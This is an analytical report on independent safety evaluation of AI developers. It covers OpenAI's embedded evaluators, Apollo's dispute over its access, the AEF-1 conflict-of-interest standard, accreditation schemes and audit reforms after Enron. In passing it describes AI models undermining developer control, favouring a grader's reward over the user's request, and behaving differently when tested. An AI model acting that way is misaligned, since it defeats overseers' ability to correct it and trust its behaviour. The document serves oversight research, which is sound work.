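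Apollo has stronger rights to publish. It plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because Apollo would have to judge files it has not seen.

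Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would have to find evidence in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company learn which claims Apollo is pursuing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations must go on record. This may discourage employees from sharing bad news.

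Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. This seemed a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. The work may still be very useful to OpenAI, but it is not equivalent to a report from Apollo.

### How close this comes to an employee's access

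Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence because Transluce chose to join the programme and has no obvious reason to make the terms sound worse than they are.

Von Arx pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to speak to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that no standards existed for embedded evaluations. It expected to deepen the relationships over time.

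Access to Slack and informal conversation matters because it lets an employee find things by accident. Someone investigating a failed test might read an old discussion and discover that the team had already argued about the same fault. An evaluator who has to request each document must first know that it exists. However, OpenAI probably doesn't let every employee see everything, so even employee-level access would have limits.

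After OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, they also criticised how it had handled its pledge. Boise State Public Radio reports that they feared the company was retreating from it. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that auditors need employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

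OpenAI describes the programme differently. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims. Her statement addresses the criticism of the programme but not the dismissals, and the radio report does not give OpenAI's reasons for them. The former employees' fears do not prove that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside evaluation. Whatever the reason, evaluators depend on employees who know the systems well, and losing a contact like Korbak could make their work harder.

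### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly about its access. Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

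Chen confirmed that the access covered OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and said it included transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, and its announcement described access only for the first. Chen may have seen one training run as a beginning, while Meinke took it as a sign of how OpenAI would interpret the whole agreement. But in the announcement OpenAI had also promised "selected public and unreleased models", which suggests more than one model, even in the first stage.

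The narrow scope is a particular problem for Apollo because of the four claims that OpenAI wants it to assess:

1. Training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not prompt them to do it.
3. They have not tried to do it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims are that something does not happen, so one clear counterexample could disprove any of them, but supporting them requires a broad search. A single training run could show that training encouraged the behaviour, but it could not rule this out for other runs, and it provides little evidence about what models have done in internal use. The fourth claim also needs broad evidence, since a monitor that works on one model could fail on the next.

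In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be far better than false reassurance, and Apollo's terms let it explain the reasons. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo may have accepted them hoping to get better terms later.

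Meinke's statement shows that an evaluator has some power even without a contractual right to more access. OpenAI wants credit for giving outsiders access, and a public complaint puts that credit at risk. But an evaluator cannot complain about every refusal without damaging the relationship, and the threat of a complaint is weaker if the company decides it does not need the evaluator.

### What limited access can find

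Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators examine or sets different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. Evaluators can reply that they would often see less if they refused such terms. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities with only two researchers and three weeks. An outsider using a finished product would have struggled to examine the internal code.

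Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also shows why access during training is useful. Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader of their answers seems to reward over what the user asked for. Someone who saw only the finished model might notice this behaviour but could not watch it develop. They also found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so records of ordinary internal use can reveal behaviour that another test would miss.

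Both sides have a good point, because finding a fault requires much less access than ruling one out. A vulnerability is real even if OpenAI chose the evaluators, supervised their visit and edited their summary. But if the evaluators find nothing, that result is only as reliable as their search was thorough. Limited access is therefore useful, provided that nobody presents the results as proof that a model or a company is safe.

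### Secrets and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff could learn things about each company that would be useful to the other. Giving more people access to a model's weights also creates more opportunities for theft, and a detailed report on faulty safeguards could help an attacker.

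These problems also arise outside AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers, security testers and product laboratories. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditors. This would protect secrets well, but the auditors would have to trust an AI system's summary when their job is often to assess such systems.

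Security measures such as company devices, escorts and background checks make leaks less likely and do little harm to an investigation, because they can still allow evaluators to see what they need. A list of approved employees to talk to can do more harm, because it can keep an evaluator from the person who knows about a fault. Limits on the evidence in the published report fall in between. Evaluators can still find a fault, but the public has to take more on trust.

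OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff lets it screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. But a company could cite the same grounds to exclude someone it finds too critical, and the evaluator might not be able to tell. Publishing the number of people a company rejects, with a general reason for each, would make abuse easier to notice without revealing anyone's private details.

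Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of giving outsiders access protect them particularly poorly. As with FrontierMath, a developer that sees hidden test questions could exploit them, and embedding evaluators in the company may increase this risk. Transluce can run some of its own tests at OpenAI, but only on the company's devices and infrastructure. Unless the agreement or the technical set-up prevents OpenAI from seeing the tests, Transluce may not be able to rely on them again.

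The hardest cases arise when the same document raises a security concern and contains an embarrassing finding. The company might sincerely believe that publishing it would help attackers, and the evaluator might sincerely believe that the public needs it. Under Transluce's agreement, the last resort is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator with technical staff would be a more credible judge, because it could read the full document in confidence and decide how much to release.

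Public authorities can also obtain evidence that a company does not want to share. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant records, while Apollo and Transluce have to ask OpenAI for them.

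## Conflict-of-interest rules and accreditation

OpenAI's agreements cover what its evaluators may see and publish, but don't address whether those evaluators have their own reasons to be lenient. Older professions deal with this problem through conflict-of-interest rules, which list the ties an assessor must avoid or disclose, and through accreditation, in which someone else checks that the assessor is competent and follows the rules. AI evaluators have written their own conflict-of-interest rules, but so far almost nobody checks whether they comply.

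### The evaluators' own standard

The rules are in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum first published in 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists Conrad Stosz as AEF-1's first author. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the forum, according to NPR, so AEF-1 comes from the people it is meant to constrain. This is normal for a young profession. American accountants, for example, wrote their own auditing standards until 2002. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

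AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. The evaluator completes a checklist, which METR, for example, has published with its reports. Bak-Coleman quotes the clauses on control and conflicts, and Adan and colleagues summarise those on access and autonomy:

- On ownership, section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
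- On disclosure, section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This includes any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator.
- On employment, the checklist asks whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".
- On access, the evaluator needs at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internals. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
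- On publication, the evaluator should control the scope, the methods and the way it presents the results.

A ban on financial control does not, as worded, prohibit fees. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter on payment, but only for embedded evaluators. Under the letter, these evaluators may not accept any reward that depends on their findings or do other significant business with frontier AI companies.

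The publication clause is the hardest to satisfy in practice. In November 2026 METR reported on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates.

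ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, and also that "we redacted a lot". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. His reasons for them were commercial secrecy and the risk of showing rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious because faster rivals would add to the danger METR was measuring. Still, METR had more control over its conclusion than over how it was presented, and AEF-1 calls for control of both.

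### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman first criticised the forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded on 3 December with a detailed attack on it. He unfairly compares its length of about 19 pages with medical journal editors' one-page conflict-of-interest policy, since AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods. He makes a better point that nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, even though medicine has decades of experience with conflicts of interest.

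Bak-Coleman illustrates his main objections with an invented evaluator called Andy. Andy has left an AI company he co-founded and given his shares to his sister. His father invested in the company and also funds Andy's evaluation group through a charity. During the evaluation, the company offers Andy a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose the job and future invitations if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

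Andy should still disclose the job offer even if no question mentions it, because the general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant conflict. But a checklist is most useful for people who would rather not disclose something, or who have not thought of it as a conflict. A vague general duty leaves them room to persuade themselves that they have nothing to report.

The wording on employment supports Bak-Coleman, because "simultaneously" leaves out a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract and an offer for next year. In his first example, METR's November report on Anthropic, one of the evaluators was only in talks with Anthropic about a job, so "No" was an accurate checklist answer on simultaneous employment. METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway, as the general duty requires, since Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the disclosures in METR's own report.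 Disclosure may not have been enough, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and a job there might have come with valuable equity. METR could have kept the evaluator away from the main judgements.

Two of his other examples concern past work. METR credited a recent former OpenAI employee on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not list the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and appears among the contributors to that model's system card. Although neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, both show that the question does not cover ties that other fields routinely record. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The forum could fix most of this by adding a look-back period and a question about talks about possible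 jobs.

The objection about competitors is also a correct reading of section 2.2, which bars control only by the company under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching the section. The evaluator might then be too harsh, or might pass Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI. In Bak-Coleman's real example, which is much milder, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

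The forum has already closed part of this gap in its September letter, which says that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies". That covers competitors as well as the company under test, but it would probably still allow a minority stake. Two American heart associations handle that situation sensibly by letting an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

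AEF-1 appears to cover shares held directly by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, so the checklist would not cover the shares Andy gave to his sister. American rules for financial auditors also treat shares held by a spouse or dependant much like the auditor's own, but they generally count a sibling's shares only if the stake is large. A co-founder's stake would usually be large enough. AEF-1 could copy that rule without requiring evaluators to investigate cousins and friends.

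Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence a current evaluation. This is his most serious objection, and better drafting would not answer it, because evaluators cannot write a rule that obliges a developer to invite them back. Adan and colleagues make a related point about AEF-1, which presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access to assess. In their view, an independent evaluator must be able to keep working across model releases and run hostile tests without risking its access. Only a long contract or a law could guarantee that. As a partial remedy, the forum's letter proposes that each company embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. A company that dropped one critic would still have to deal with the others.

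Finally, he objects that donors to evaluation can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and gives his invented father as an example. AEF-1's bar on financial control does not cover a donor who merely owns shares in the company being tested. Full disclosure of donors' investments would go beyond what most fields ask, since journals generally require disclosure of who paid for a study but not of the funder's other holdings. However, it would be reasonable for a donor who supplies a large share of an evaluator's budget. Grants still leave an evaluator freer than help from developers does. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's free credits as only partly under its control.

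The forum does not seem to have publicly answered the December objections. Even if it adopted every change Bak-Coleman wants, evaluators would still complete the checklist themselves.

### How accreditation works

Accreditation has an outside body check the organizations that issue certificates. A software company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, hires a certification body, which audits the company and decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certification body by reading its files and watching its auditors at work, and it returns at intervals. If it finds serious failings, it can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

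Teams from other countries' accreditation bodies check each accreditation body against the international standard ISO/IEC 17011. If they are satisfied, members of the arrangement accept one another's accreditations. The final check is therefore made by peers, which is only partly reassuring. EU law adds some protection. Each member state may have only one national accreditation body, which must not seek profit or compete with the certifiers, and the government must monitor it. A European certifier therefore usually cannot choose an accreditor for its leniency, whereas in the United States several accreditation bodies compete.

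Three ISO/IEC standards set out what certifiers must do to stay impartial.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. A certifier may not design, make, install or sell the product it certifies, or advise the client on it. The person who makes the final certification decision must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier must also have a way to hear from people with different interests in its work, and no single interest may dominate. These people can go to the authorities or the accreditation body if the certifier's managers ignore their advice on impartiality.

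ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs some part of its work. The 2015 edition allows clients to pay their certifiers but describes this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. Certifiers must keep identifying threats, including familiarity, intimidation and the temptation to approve their own earlier work, and show how they deal with them. They may not sell management-system consulting, and someone who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing that client.

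ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, keeping its impartiality rules, and mainly adds requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers plan audits.

These rules would be awkward for some AI evaluators. Reporting a weakness to a developer is ordinary assessment work, but designing the repair would count as consulting. Goodfire, for example, probably could not help OpenAI improve its training and then certify the result. A ban on advice would deprive developers of needed help when few people understand the problem well enough to fix it. Evaluators could partly solve this by having one group help with the repair and another check it.

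Accreditation specific to AI is still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal provisions on evaluation and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent third party, with some allowing either. Dubai's international financial centre has the most explicit certification scheme in the sample, created when its data protection commissioner extended an existing power to accredit certifiers to cover AI. For advanced models, most accreditation schemes are still proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one body to both accredit and fund evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on developers for income, but one that lost favour with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its funding.

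### What a certificate leaves out

A developer could hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerous model. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents and a hiring model that produces biased results. An audit of the management system would confirm that the company has a process for assessing risk, but it would not test the model. The certificate also applies only to the part of the organisation named in its scope.

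The same limit applies when an evaluator submits to an audit. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, an outside auditor examined the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. A Type 1 report covers whether controls, in this case security controls, are suitably designed at a particular date. That should be useful to a developer worried about leaks, but it does not show whether METR's estimate of a model's abilities is right.

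Learning about the model requires testing a specific claim about it. Brown recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial results. It distinguishes the party responsible for the system, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the independent practitioner and the people who rely on the report. It also requires suitable criteria. An auditor can verify that selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance, but not that a model "is fair".

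Brown's audit firm would benefit if this approach spread, but he acknowledges its shortcomings. When the EU's Digital Services Act required large online platforms to have independent audits, the European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. Audit firms handled questions about procedure well but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any agreed criteria and each firm had to develop its own.

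Sampling is another difficulty, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. For a model that answers ten million similar requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. To assess the risk of rare and catastrophic failures, an auditor has to examine safeguards and the model's workings as well as count bad answers.

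### Financial auditing after Enron

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other services to the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States in several ways:

- Auditors may not sell clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. The client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must approve any permitted services and also hires and oversees the auditor.
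- The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the client's audit after five years. The firm itself can stay.
- If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes a senior finance post, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.
- A new public board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

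The best evidence is for inspection. Some foreign governments refused to let in inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so only some foreign companies listed in the United States had auditors who faced inspection. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in internal controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began. The study was not randomised, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the earlier similarity makes those differences a less likely explanation.

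*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

The evidence for consulting bans is weaker than the Enron story might suggest. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared auditors' fees with later corrections to company accounts. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing information systems or for internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned. Fees for unspecified other services showed some link, while clients that bought more tax services had fewer corrections. The ban may still be worthwhile, because it removes a reason for outsiders to doubt an honest audit.

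The evidence on partner rotation is mixed. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the board's data on American audits and found no evidence that quality fell the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. But *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to be careful. An AI evaluator could get some of that benefit without rotation by having a second team review its records.

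The case for cooling-off periods is also unsettled. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that the accounts of companies with former partners of their audit firm as officers or directors looked more manipulated than other companies' accounts did. Other studies, of people hired straight from the auditor, found little effect. A one-year cooling-off period is also a short wait for someone hoping for a much better-paid job.

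The reform did not make audits reliably good. The board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. But inspectors found these deficiencies more than twenty years after the reform, in a profession with settled standards.

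Moves from the board to audit firms also created conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists came through former board staff who had joined KPMG and one employee still at the board who hoped to follow them. KPMG could then revise its files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI regulator that re-checked evaluators' work would also need to keep its inspection plans secret and set rules on where its staff could work after leaving.

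The most useful thing AI evaluators could copy is a public inspector that the firms cannot dismiss and whose funding does not depend on their goodwill. The board's budget comes mainly from compulsory fees on listed companies. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a similar body for the EU that would vet evaluators, periodically review their fitness, and audit their methods and results. Its conduct rules would follow the board's model, and its members might have to be independent of the industry.

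### Threats to independence and the rules against them

In the table, "good" means an experiment or a strong comparison supports the rule, "mixed" means studies disagree, and "little" means the case for it rests mainly on reasoning or isolated examples. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI.

| Threat | Rule aimed at it | Evidence for the rule | Do AI evaluators follow it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
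| The company chooses and pays its assessor | Central payment, random assignment and re-checks | Good, from Gujarat, for the combination | No. METR takes no fee, but developers still choose whom to admit |
| Payment depends on the findings | Ban such payment | Little, though few people would defend the practice | The forum's letter calls for it; METR accepts no fees at all |
| The assessor also sells advice | Ban consulting for the same client | Mixed | Accredited certifiers must; evaluators have no binding rule |
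| A past or future job with the company | Look-back disclosure, recusal and a cooling-off period | Mixed | Partly. The AEF-1 question covers only current jobs |
| A competitor owns or controls the assessor | Bar control and disclose smaller stakes | Little | Partly. AEF-1 requires disclosure; the letter bars ownership |
| Relatives hold shares | Treat close relatives' holdings as the assessor's own | Little | Partly. AEF-1 seems to cover spouses and dependants |
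| Assessor and client grow too familiar | Rotate the people in charge | Mixed | No common rule |
| Fear of losing future access | Guarantee access by law or long contract | Little, because hardly anyone has tried it | No |
| The company edits the report | Give the assessor editorial control and the right to disclose redactions | Little | It varies. Apollo has stronger rights than Transluce |
| Donors own shares in AI companies | Disclose large donors' holdings | Little | Some name their donors, but AEF-1 does not require donors' holdings |
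| The assessor is careless or unqualified | Accreditation and public inspection | Good for inspection in financial auditing; little for accreditation | No, apart from some commercial certifiers |
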